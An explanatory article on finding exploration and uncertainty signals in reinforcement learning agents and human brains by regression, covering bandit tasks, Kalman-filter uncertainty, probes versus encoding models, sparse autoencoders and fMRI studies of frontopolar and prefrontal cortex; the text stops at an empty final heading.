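# Finding exploration and uncertainty signals inside reinforcement learning agents by regression

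## The variables, the tasks and the two directions of regression

A reinforcement learning agent is a program, now usually a neural network, that learns from rewards which actions to take. It has to divide its actions between exploitation (taking the action that has brought the best rewards so far) and exploration (trying others that might bring better ones). It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent tries an unfamiliar action because an internal signal marks that action as uncertain or only because its choices are noisy. To look for the difference inside the network, a researcher can calculate quantities such as the value of each action and the uncertainty about that value for every trial of a task, then use regression to find the parts of the network whose activity varies with them.

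Neuroscientists developed this approach to study brains. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes the founding case, a 1997 study by Schultz and colleagues in which the firing of dopamine neurons tracked the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. Later researchers computed other variables of this kind and correlated them with brain scans of people making choices. The variables and the regressions carry over to artificial networks with little change.

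### The bandit task and its variables

The standard task for studying exploration is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". On each trial, the agent picks one of two or more options, called arms, and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution. It doesn't see what reward the other arms would have given. A choice affects later trials only through the information it provides, so the agent only has to learn each arm's average reward.

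The value of a state or an action is the reward an agent can expect from it. In tasks with many steps this means the sum of all future rewards, with each further step counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The prediction error compares what happened with what the agent expected. Jensen writes it, for a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In a bandit, no later state depends on the choice, so the formula reduces to δ = r − Q(a), where Q(a) is the current estimate of arm a's value.

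An estimate of value can be more or less certain. The usual measure is the standard deviation σ of the agent's probability distribution over an arm's average reward. This uncertainty falls as the agent samples the arm. The noise in single rewards does not fall, however often the agent pulls. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, keep the two apart as estimation uncertainty and risk, and only estimation uncertainty gives an agent a reason to explore. For two arms A and B it yields two variables:

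relative uncertainty: RU = σ(A) − σ(B)

total uncertainty: TU = √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))

Relative uncertainty matters for directed exploration, in which the agent chooses an option because it is uncertain and so informative. A common algorithm for this is upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus proportional to σ to each arm's value and picks the arm with the highest sum. Total uncertainty matters for random exploration, in which choices become more variable without favouring the informative option. In Thompson sampling, the usual example, the agent draws one random number from its distribution for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw, so its choices vary more when the distributions are wider.

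### A worked example

The Kalman filter is the rule that updates value and uncertainty optimally when rewards follow a normal distribution. After each pull it changes only the arm that the agent chose:

gain: α = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

new mean: Q + α(r − Q)

new variance: σ² − ασ²

Here τ² is the variance of the noise in individual rewards. The gain is an adaptive learning rate that is near 1 when the agent's uncertainty is large compared with the noise and near 0 when the agent has seen many rewards.

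Suppose both arms start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, and the noise variance is 10. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* used the same settings to model the choices of 44 people in a bandit experiment by the psychologist Samuel Gershman. The agent pulls arm A and receives 6. The prediction error is 6 − 0 = 6, and the gain is 100/(100 + 10) = 0.909.

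| | Arm A before | Arm A after | Arm B (not chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Q | 0 | 5.45 | 0 |
| Variance σ² | 100 | 9.09 | 100 |
| Standard deviation σ | 10 | 3.02 | 10 |

Relative uncertainty, A minus B, is now −6.98 and total uncertainty is √109.09 = 10.44. A greedy agent would choose A every time from here on. Under UCB, A scores 5.45 + 3.02c and B scores 10c, where c is the size of the bonus, so the agent chooses B if c is above about 0.78. Under Thompson sampling, the difference between the two draws has mean 5.45 and standard deviation 10.44, so the agent chooses A with probability Φ(5.45/10.44), about 0.70, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If B kept its mean of 0 but had the same variance as A, total uncertainty would drop to 4.26 and the probability of choosing A would rise to 0.90.

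The new variance does not depend on the reward. With these settings, an arm that the agent has pulled n times has variance 10/(n + 0.1) and mean S/(n + 0.1), where S is the sum of its rewards. (For n = 1 and S = 6, this again gives 9.09 and 5.45.) In a stationary bandit, uncertainty therefore depends only on the number of pulls, so a network unit that tracks uncertainty may just be counting them. The count is also correlated with value, because an agent that prefers the better arm pulls it more often and so becomes more certain about it.

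### The choice regression

Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, separated two families of exploration algorithm by the way uncertainty affects choices. The equation that came out of this work puts both into one regression on an agent's choices:

P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the difference in value, Q(A) − Q(B). The weight w₁ measures how strongly choices follow that difference regardless of uncertainty. w₂ measures directed exploration. When it is positive, the more uncertain arm gains an advantage that does not depend on its value. w₃ measures random exploration, because V/TU shrinks as total uncertainty grows, so the value difference guides the choice less. According to Tomov and colleagues, the equation reduces to UCB when w₃ is zero, to Thompson sampling when w₂ is zero, and to softmax exploration, where only the value difference counts, when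 both are zero. Textbook Thompson sampling, as in the worked example, is the case w₁ = w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1. The numbering is not standard. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, fitted the same equation with w₂ on V/TU and w₃ on relative uncertainty.

A graph of P(A) against V shows the two kinds of exploration. Relative uncertainty shifts the curve sideways, so the agent prefers the more uncertain arm even when the values are equal. Total uncertainty flattens the curve without moving its midpoint.

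Tomov and colleagues built a task that varies relative and total uncertainty separately. For each new pair of arms, they told 31 people in a scanner whether each arm was safe (the same payment on all ten trials) or risky (payments with a variance of 16 around a fixed mean). Swapping the labels of one risky and one safe arm reverses relative uncertainty without changing total uncertainty, while going from two safe arms to two risky ones raises only total uncertainty. People leaned towards the risky arm, and swapping the labels moved the midpoint of the curve (p = 0.000005). The curve was flatter with two risky arms, as predicted, but this effect was weak (p = 0.07). Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found both effects, each with p below 0.001, in 116 people who played a very similar task online.

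Tomov and colleagues estimated w₁ = 0.166, w₂ = 0.175 and w₃ = 0.005. Ranking the three by size would be a mistake, because V/TU can be so large that even a tiny weight on it has a large effect. After one pull of each of two safe arms, for example, total uncertainty in their model is about 0.004, so a value difference of 10 makes V/TU larger than 2,000. With these weights, the three terms in the worked example are 0.91, −1.22 and 0.003, and P(A) is about 0.38. An average participant would therefore be more likely to try the other arm than to repeat the one that had just given a reward of 6.

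In the online study, a regression with value alone had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of the variation in choices that a model captures) of 0.245. Adding relative uncertainty raised it to 0.317, and then adding V/TU raised it only slightly, to 0.332, although the full equation still scored best after the standard penalties for extra parameters. So both kinds of exploration appear in human choices, and in this task directed exploration explains more of the variation.

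A single positive w₂ may be too simple to describe people. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* measured exploration in a setting where it did not compete with earning rewards, which allowed far more exploration trials. It found that people tend to avoid uncertain options when overall uncertainty is high. A regression with one fixed uncertainty bonus would average over this change of sign.

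### Where the variables come from

None of these variables is observable. A researcher has to compute them, and there are three ways to do so, which can disagree.

One way to get the variables is to fit a model to the behaviour of the person or agent. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* combined two learning rules with four choice rules, compared how well the eight resulting models predicted people's choices in a four-armed bandit, and used the best one to analyse the brain scans. *Frontopolar cortex and decision-making efficiency* fitted the parameters of a Kalman filter to choices, including a starting estimate of 67.78 shared by all the slot machines, and then assigned each machine a value on every trial. It counted a choice of the machine with the highest estimated value as exploitation and any other choice as exploration, so other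 parameter values would have moved some trials from one class to the other. A fitted model comes closest to what the subject actually did, but its errors carry over into every later result.

An ideal observer is a learner that applies probability theory correctly to the true structure of the task, so it needs no fitting. Tomov and colleagues computed their variables this way, using the true prior and noise variance. They had told participants what these were and given them four practice blocks. For an artificial agent, the ideal observer is often easy to write down because the researcher also wrote the program that generates the tasks. If an arm pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, its expected value after k rewards in n pulls is (k + 1)/(n + 2). However, an agent with a different prior or a leaky memory will have estimates that differ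 from the correct ones, so a weak correlation can mean either that the agent has no uncertainty signal or that it computes one badly.

A third option, available for artificial agents but not for brains, is to read the variable from the agent's own outputs. Many agents include a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward during training. Some have an ensemble of networks that each estimate the same value, and the variance between their estimates serves as the measure of uncertainty. Others receive a novelty bonus, an extra reward in situations they have rarely met. Using these outputs requires no assumptions about what the agent ought to believe, but it can make a regression trivial. If the critic's value is a weighted sum of the units in the last layer, a regression on those units will predict it perfectly, because it only recovers weights already in the network. A successful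 regression is informative when it uses units from earlier layers, or from parts of the network that do not feed the critic.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the activations

Whether there is a prediction error to find in an agent's units depends on how the agent learns. In most deep reinforcement learning, experience changes the weights, the strengths of the connections between units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, whose network estimated the chance of winning from each board position. The training code computed a prediction error from what happened next, then used backpropagation to adjust the weights to reduce that error. The forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, produced only the estimate, so a researcher who recorded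 every unit during a game would have no reason to expect a prediction error among them.

The same applies to uncertainty. A common exploration rule, which Jensen also covers, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small fixed probability ε. This rule needs no uncertainty signal, so a search for one could fail for that reason alone.

Meta-reinforcement learning agents can learn a new task while their weights stay fixed. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network with 48 hidden units, whose feedback connections carry information from trial to trial. On each trial it received the last reward, the last action and the trial number. It trained on 20,000 bandits of 100 trials each, with new payoff probabilities for each bandit. They then fixed the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested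 the network on 300 new bandits. It still learned which arm was better. Averaged over the best five of 100 randomly drawn training settings, it lost less reward than UCB or Thompson sampling and more than the Gittins index, the optimal solution for this kind of problem. When they removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance.

Such a network stores what it learns about a new bandit only in its activations, so its forward pass must combine each new reward with a memory of earlier ones. This is why researchers look for prediction errors in these agents and not in agents like TD-Gammon. However, the network could combine rewards without explicitly computing a prediction error. The Kalman filter gets 5.45 by multiplying an error of 6 by a gain of 0.909, while the formula S/(n + 0.1) gets the same number from a running sum and a count. The two procedures produce identical choices on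 every trial, so only measurements inside the network can show which of them, if either, it uses.

### Encoding and decoding

With the variables in hand, a researcher can run the regression in either direction. An encoding regression predicts the activation of one unit from the model variables. For unit i on trial t:

hᵢ(t) = b₀ + b₁Q(t) + b₂δ(t) + b₃RU(t) + b₄TU(t) + error

Each unit has its own equation of this form, and b₃ is the change in the unit's activation when relative uncertainty rises by one and the other variables stay the same. Most brain-imaging studies fit the same kind of equation to small patches of brain tissue instead of units, and adjust for the haemodynamic response, the delayed change in blood flow that the scanner measures.

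A decoding regression, which people who work on neural networks call a probe, predicts one variable from many activations at once:

RU(t) ≈ c + w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + w_M h_M(t)

These w's are separate from the weights of the choice regression. Decoding is the more sensitive of the two directions. A signal too weak to detect in any one unit may be detectable in a combination of hundreds, partly because the decoder can use some units to cancel the noise in others. Good prediction on held-out trials shows that the layer contains the information, subject to controls for what a probe can learn by itself.

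However, a variable can be decodable from a network that never computes it. Suppose some units hold the last reward and others hold the old value estimate. A decoder that gives the reward a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of −1 recovers the prediction error exactly, even if the network never subtracts one from the other.

### Why decoding weights do not localise a signal

It is tempting to fit a decoder, look for the units with the largest weights, and conclude that the signal is there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this fails, with an example that takes two lines. Let s be the signal of interest and d an unrelated disturbance, and let two channels record

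x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, which suggests that the two channels matter equally, but x₂ contains no signal. It has a nonzero weight because subtracting it cancels the noise in x₁. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which restates the example for machine learning, calls a variable like x₂ a suppressor and notes that common methods for explaining the outputs of trained models also assign importance to such variables.

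Encoding regressions locate the signal correctly in this case, since regressing x₁ on s gives a coefficient of 1 and regressing x₂ on s gives 0. They are less sensitive than the decoder for detecting whether the signal is present at all. If the disturbance has four times the variance of the signal, s accounts for only a fifth of the variance of x₁, while the decoder reconstructs s without error.

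The misleading weight can be the larger one. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two conditions have different averages in channel 1 (1.5 and −1.5) but the same average in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 correlates with the condition at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04. The optimal linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

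Haufe and colleagues also supply a remedy. They call the decoder's weight vector a filter, and they convert it into a pattern, which indicates how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel. For a single decoded variable ŝ the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Up to a constant factor, this is the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. In the two-line example the weights (1, −1) turn into the pattern (1, 0), and in the classifier example the weights (1, 2) also turn into (1, 0). For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares the result is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the target variable itself, so the repaired decoder ends up as a set of one-variable encoding regressions. One can read the original weights directly only if the channels do not correlate with one another. Haufe and colleagues consider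 that almost never true of brain data, and there is little reason to expect it of units in the same network layer, which share their inputs.

Tests on neural networks support this. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compared filters (a classifier's weights) with patterns as ways to find the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept. In simulated activations with a known concept direction, the pattern recovered that direction, while the weights deviated from it by an amount that depended on the disturbance. The weights were also sensitive to random seeds and to the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), especially when data were scarce. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and trained each probe five times on overlapping parts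 of the data. For the least similar pair of the five versions, the median cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.82 and 0.84 in the two models for the weights, and 0.99 in both for the patterns. So ranking units by probe weight is wrong in principle, and the ranking can also change with the sample of trials.

Haufe and colleagues point out that the converted pattern is only as good as the decoder behind it. If the decoder has learned something that accompanies the variable, such as a count of trials instead of uncertainty, the pattern will show where the count is encoded. They also remark that a surgeon who chooses what to cut by classifier weights could remove healthy tissue and miss the tissue that matters. The equivalent in a network is ablation, which sets a unit to zero or to its average to see what changes. If the units are chosen by decoding weight, some of them may have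 nothing to do with the signal.

### Sparse autoencoders

Everything so far treats the single unit as the natural place for a signal. In many networks it is not. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, and one variable often spreads over many units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations h of one layer into a longer list of features f, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

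f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder matrix E, the decoder matrix D and the constants b and c so that ĥ comes close to h while most latents stay at zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each latent then stands for one recognisable thing. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder is trained without anyone specifying which variables to find.

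A researcher can use the latents in place of units in an encoding regression to find which of them follows relative uncertainty. A latent can also serve as a detector by itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists the activation of a learned feature alongside the linear probe as a way to read a concept from a layer. Haufe's distinction also applies to latents. A row of E is a filter, since it computes a latent from the activations. The matching column of D serves as a pattern. It gives the latent's contribution to each unit, so a researcher can inspect it to see where in the layer the latent appears.

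Sparse autoencoders have two limitations that matter particularly for exploration signals. They never reconstruct activations exactly, and a variable represented only in the reconstruction error has no latent. They are also poorly suited to a quantity like total uncertainty, which has some value on every trial and changes gradually. Because training penalizes each active latent, the autoencoder may split such a quantity into several latents that each cover part of its range, and then no single latent will correlate strongly with it.

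## Brain-imaging studies of exploration

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygenation across the brain about every two seconds, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Model-based fMRI runs the encoding regression on each voxel. Most exploration studies that use it find signals in the frontal lobes, but they differ on which region carries which kind of uncertainty. Few test whether the activity helps predict a person's choices.

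### From choices to a brain map

The safe-and-risky experiment by Tomov and colleagues is a convenient example, because their paper describes every step. The researcher first chooses a learning model and fits its free parameters, such as a learning rate, to people's choices. Tomov and colleagues used an ideal observer for the learning, so they only had to fit the weights of the choice regression. The model then goes through the same choices and rewards that the person experienced, which gives a value for each variable on every trial. In the worked example with two arms, the absolute value of relative uncertainty, |RU|, is 0 before the first choice and 6.98 before the second, while total uncertainty falls from 14.14 to 10.44. (They used the absolute value because it is arbitrary which arm counts as the first.)

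The haemodynamic response peaks about five seconds after a burst of neural activity. To allow for this delay, the researcher places a spike at the start of each trial, as high as the variable on that trial, and convolves the spikes with the response curve h. In other words, each spike becomes a copy of the response curve, scaled by the spike's height, and the copies add up where they overlap:

X(t) = Σₖ xₖ h(t − tₖ)

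Here xₖ is the variable on trial k, and tₖ is the time at which that trial began. In this experiment, trials began about 11 seconds apart.

Next comes a general linear model, an ordinary multiple regression with one equation per voxel. For the signal y(t) in one voxel, Tomov and colleagues fitted

y(t) = β₀ + β₁X_|RU| + β₂X_TU + β₃X_|V| + β₄X_|V|/TU + other regressors + error

The other regressors covered button presses, feedback, head movement and the trials on which the person chose the first arm. Before the fit, software aligns the images, warps each brain to a standard template, blurs the data slightly and filters out slow drift, which can correlate by chance with a slowly changing variable. Tomov and colleagues did not assign the variation shared by the four variables to any one of them in advance.

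Every person now has one β₁ per voxel. A t-test across people tests whether its average differs from zero, so a strong effect in two or three participants isn't enough. Running the test at every voxel creates a multiple-comparisons problem. With 100,000 voxels and no real effect anywhere, about 100 would still pass a threshold of p < 0.001. Tomov and colleagues therefore used that threshold only to form clusters of neighbouring voxels, then kept the clusters that were too large to be plausible by chance, with a 5% risk of even one false cluster in the whole map. An alternative is to choose a region in advance, usually a small sphere around a location from an earlier study, and run a single test there.

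### How much a wrong learning rate matters

All of this rests on a model whose parameters may be wrong. Suppose a voxel follows a true variable x, but the researcher's model produces a different version, x′. If both have a variance of 1, the regression finds the true coefficient multiplied by ρ, the correlation between the two versions. For T trials and a ratio c of signal to noise, the t-statistic is approximately

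t = ρc√T / √(1 + c²(1 − ρ²))

The effect of a wrong parameter therefore depends on how far it lowers ρ, which for prediction errors is surprisingly little. In a bandit whose average rewards stay fixed, the worst possible mistake is to set the model's learning rate to 1 when the person's is close to 0. The person's prediction error is then the reward minus a constant, and the model's is the reward minus the previous reward. These correlate at 1/√2, or 0.71. With 50 trials and c = 1, the t-statistic drops from 7.1 to 4.1, which is still significant at p < 0.001. A less extreme mistake, a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, gives a correlation of 0.92 for prediction errors and 0.69 for values.

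Real data show the same tolerance for different learning rates. Sixteen people had their brains scanned while they learned the value of a stimulus that paid either 0 or 40 cents. For most of them, the best learning rate explained activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the brain, better than the worst one by less than 2 units of log-likelihood, which statisticians regard as barely worth mentioning.

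Uncertainty estimates can be just as insensitive to a wrong parameter. In the worked example, the correct noise variance is 10. If a researcher assumed 40 instead, the standard deviations calculated for an arm before each of its first ten pulls would still correlate at 0.98 with the correct ones.

A map of prediction errors in the brain hardly depends on a person's exact learning rate. This makes a signal easier to find, but the map is little help in choosing between models. The signal is also harder to identify, because with fixed average rewards, reward correlates with the prediction error at 0.71 or more, whatever the learning rate. A region that responds only to reward will therefore show up as a prediction-error region. A stricter test is to enter reward and expected value as separate regressors and check that activity rises with reward and falls with expected value. The task can also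 help if it makes the competing variables diverge and includes enough trials to tell them apart.

### Frontopolar cortex and the decision to explore

*Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006) began this line of work. Participants, 14 according to *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, chose among four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted over 300 trials. The payoff of an unplayed machine becomes more uncertain over time because it may have drifted, so uncertainty depends on more than the number of pulls.

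Daw and colleagues used a fitted model to label each choice as exploitation (choosing the machine with the highest estimated value) or exploration. Frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was more active during exploratory choices. Activity in the striatum and in ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, had the pattern expected of regions that guide choices by value. Daw and colleagues concluded that people switch between exploratory and exploitative modes.

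The result is a correlation between brain activity and a label that the model derived from the choices. It does not show whether the frontopolar signal would improve predictions of the next choice. The label also combines directed and random exploration, since a person may pass over the best machine either to learn about another or by mistake.

Exploratory trials differ from exploitative ones in other ways too. *Control of entropy in neural models of environmental state* (Muller, Mars and colleagues, 2019) found that people in another four-armed bandit task switched responses and missed rewards more often while exploring. Switching, missed rewards and uncertainty about which arm was best together explained most of the difference in brain activity between the exploratory and exploitative phases. The review *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* raises another possibility,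 citing later studies that found the region tracks the value of the options a person did not choose.

An uncertain learning rate can also make the regression misleading, as data from Daw's experiment show. Fitting the regression in ventromedial prefrontal cortex with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 gives a significant effect of prediction error at low rates and of value at high rates. At a low rate the estimated value hardly changes, so the prediction error follows the reward, while at a high rate the estimated value itself follows recent rewards. The region may simply respond to the size of the payoff, in which case the choice of learning rate determines whether that response is labelled prediction error or value.

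### Relative and total uncertainty

Badre, Doll and colleagues (2012), in *Rostrolateral prefrontal cortex and individual differences in uncertainty-driven exploration*, replaced the two-way label with a continuous variable. They found that activity in rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the frontopolar region, followed relative uncertainty from trial to trial in people whose exploratory choices depended on it, which distinguished them from people whose choices did not. This links the signal to behaviour across people, but doesn't show that a person was more likely to explore on trials when their signal was stronger. Badre and colleagues also found an effect of total uncertainty in right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further back and higher up. According to Tomov and colleagues, the task had been designed to vary expected value, not uncertainty.

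Tomov and colleagues used their safe-and-risky task to test for relative uncertainty signals in right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex and total uncertainty signals in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In the whole-brain map for relative uncertainty, a cluster appeared in right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex but did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. The only cluster that survived was a large negative one centred on the visual areas at the back of the brain. For total uncertainty, clusters survived correction in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in many other places, including the anterior insula, the thalamus and the parietal lobe.

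They then tested 10-millimetre spheres around the two locations from Badre and colleagues. In the rostrolateral sphere, relative uncertainty had a significant effect (p = 0.003), total uncertainty did not (p = 0.58), and the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.006). In the dorsolateral sphere, total uncertainty had a significant effect (p = 0.002) and relative uncertainty did not (p = 0.48), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The evidence that the rostrolateral region responds more to relative uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that the dorsolateral region responds more to total uncertainty.

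Tomov and colleagues then tested whether the brain signal improves predictions of choices beyond the model's variables alone. A person's own uncertainty can differ from the ideal observer's, and their choices should depend on their own. To estimate each person's uncertainty, the researchers took the signal in each voxel five seconds after trial onset, subtracted the fitted contributions of all other regressors, and solved the regression for |RU| or TU. They then added this estimate to the choice regression as an extra predictor. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower is better.

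| Decoded signal added to the choice regression | Region | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6410.0 |
| Relative uncertainty | Rostrolateral | 6406.5 |
| Total uncertainty | Rostrolateral | 6421.6 |
| Relative uncertainty | Dorsolateral | 6418.9 |
| Total uncertainty | Dorsolateral | 6358.5 |
| Relative and total uncertainty | Rostrolateral and dorsolateral, respectively | 6359.0 |

Each region's signal improved the prediction of choices only when used for the variable that region was supposed to carry, which is the best evidence in this literature that such signals are related to choices. Total uncertainty from the dorsolateral region lowered the BIC by more than 51 points. Relative uncertainty from the rostrolateral region lowered it by only 3.5, although that region had the clearer preference for one variable. Adding the rostrolateral signal to an equation that already included the dorsolateral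 one did not lower the BIC further, but it did improve a more lenient criterion.

Tomov and colleagues compared fits to the same trials and did not predict new ones, so "prediction" here means a better fit after a penalty. Choices and decoded signals were also not completely separate, although they argue that the analysis is not circular because they did not use choices to define the brain regression. That regression included a regressor for trials on which the person chose the first arm, and the decoding step subtracts its estimated contribution.

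Tomov and colleagues used a further regression to look for a brain region that combines value and uncertainty. They summed the three weighted terms of the choice regression into a single decision value and found one cluster, in the left motor cortex, that was more active when the decision value was close to zero. Adding the decoded decision value to the choice regression lowered the BIC by only 2. The correlation also disappeared when they controlled for reaction time. They suggest that this is because close decisions take longer, which would make reaction time part of the same process, but the result is equally consistent with the region simply staying active for longer on slow trials.

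No brain region's activity tracked V/TU, the term that stands for random exploration. The authors point out that Thompson sampling would not need such a region, because total uncertainty would show up as extra variability in the decision signal. The unexplained variance in motor cortex did increase with squared total uncertainty, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.05).

There is also evidence from an intervention on the rostrolateral region. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) inhibited right frontopolar cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull, which reduced directed exploration but did not change random exploration. This is consistent with a relative-uncertainty signal in that region, but the region could be necessary for directed exploration without representing relative uncertainty.

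### A drug that changed exploration

*Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* reports a study in which 31 men played Daw's four-armed task in a brain scanner on three days, once after taking L-dopa (which the body turns into dopamine), once after haloperidol (which blocks a type of dopamine receptor), and once after a placebo. The study classed exploratory choices as directed if the man picked the most uncertain machine and as random otherwise. L-dopa lowered the share of directed exploration by 2.8 percentage points compared with placebo (p < 0.001) and left random exploration unchanged. Haloperidol had no clear effect on either.

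The study replicated Daw's main imaging contrast with more than twice as many participants. Exploratory choices came with more activity in frontopolar cortex, the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal lobe), the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Activity in ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex was higher during exploitation. The study found no difference in brain activity between directed and random exploration. L-dopa changed behaviour but had no measurable effect on the exploration signals thought to produce it, either across the whole brain or in seven regions chosen in advance. The sample of 31 may have been too small to show an effect, and blood oxygenation measures dopamine only indirectly.

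In an analysis they describe as exploratory, the researchers then tested whether L-dopa weakens a signal of uncertainty summed over all four machines. Under placebo, no region's activity correlated significantly with this sum after correction for multiple comparisons. The correlation was weaker under L-dopa than under placebo in the left posterior insula (corrected p = 0.031). It was also weaker in the anterior insula and the cingulate, but those differences were significant only without correction. Like Daw's study, this one correlated brain activity with the model's variables and labels but did not test whether brain activity improves the prediction of choices.

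### Where the studies disagree

The studies differ on whether total uncertainty affects choices. Tomov and colleagues found that it made choices more variable. In the dopamine study, adding a term for this effect slightly worsened the prediction of held-out data, from an average log-likelihood of −0.598 per choice to −0.600. The tasks were very different, since Tomov and colleagues used two arms labeled by risk and the dopamine study used four slot machines with drifting payoffs. The dopamine study's model also included a tendency to repeat the last choice, which the choice regression of Tomov and colleagues lacks.

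The two studies also link total uncertainty to different regions. The dopamine study emphasises the insula and the anterior cingulate, while Tomov and colleagues emphasise the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They focused on that region because of the earlier result by Badre and colleagues. Their corrected map also included the anterior insula and part of the cingulate, so the findings partly agree.

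A more serious problem is that the two studies use region names differently. The peak that the dopamine study calls right frontopolar cortex is at (39, 34, 28) in standard coordinates, in millimetres. That is about 42 millimetres from the centre of the rostrolateral sphere in Tomov and colleagues, at (36, 56, −8), but only 7 millimetres from the centre of their dorsolateral sphere, at (38, 30, 34). The dopamine study's "frontopolar" exploration signal therefore lies inside the region where Tomov and colleagues report total uncertainty, and can't count as a replication of the relative-uncertainty signal.

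More recent work again finds the signal in a different place. In *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions*, Chan, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people options with several possible payoffs. For one point, participants could either eliminate one of an option's possible payoffs or reveal a new option. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus tracked the value of reducing uncertainty, and activity in the anterior cingulate tracked the value of looking for something new. People with a stronger intraparietal signal chose to reduce uncertainty more often (r = 0.44, p = 0.042). This correlation is again a comparison between people and doesn't test single choices. The value of reducing uncertainty was defined as the payoff multiplied by its standard deviation, so the intraparietal signal mixes uncertainty with reward.

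Muller and colleagues found an uncertainty signal in medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that other studies associate with value. They analysed only trials at least five away from any switch between arms, so a change of action could not explain the result. But uncertainty in their task correlated at −0.93 with the value of the chosen arm, and they acknowledge that one could describe the same signal as value. Studies may disagree about regions partly because each task ties uncertainty to something else, such as value, difficulty or switching, and the regression then finds the region that responds to the combination.

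### Using a network to predict the brain

All these studies begin with variables defined by a researcher. In 2026, two groups instead used the activations of artificial networks to explain brain activity, without first deciding what each unit represents.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal neural representations of exploration* (Scherf, 2026) compared a deep reinforcement learning network with people who played a three-armed bandit in the scanner. The network's activation patterns for the different actions were close together when rewards were low and exploration was frequent, and they separated as value increased. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had a matching structure. The paper reports a significant link with behaviour only in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where people whose patterns separated faster with value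 also showed exploration that depended more closely on value. The work is a preliminary conference abstract that reports no sample size or test statistics. Because both the people and the network explored more when rewards were low, the patterns could also reflect value alone.

The other group used video games. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of 21 people who had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. They gave a text description of what each person saw to large reasoning models (language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering) and recorded the activations just before the models produced any output. They then used penalised regression to predict the signal in each voxel from these activations, with separate regressors for button presses, the game and level, and time. They did the same with two deep reinforcement learning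 agents trained on the games.

On held-out data, the best reasoning models reached correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 with activity in visual regions, while the better of the two agents stayed below 0.015. The advantage was also about tenfold in frontal and other regions, where all correlations were lower. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to only 1% of the variance, although much of the rest is noise that no model could predict. A reasoning model with random weights predicted brain activity about as well as the trained agents did, and training raised its score more than sixfold. A small but reliable correlation between an agent's units and brain activity is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned the same variables as a person.

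Botos and colleagues also tested what their regression had picked up. Shuffling the order of the activations within a game reduced the fit, so the fit depended on what was happening at each moment. Giving the model more hints about the games or cutting the game history to a tenth of its length made little difference. They conclude that the fit comes from the representation of the current state of the game and not from learning or planning. An uncertainty signal depends on what a player has already tried, so removing nine tenths of the history should have reduced the fit if such a signal had contributed much to it.

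## How reading an artificial network differs from imaging a brain

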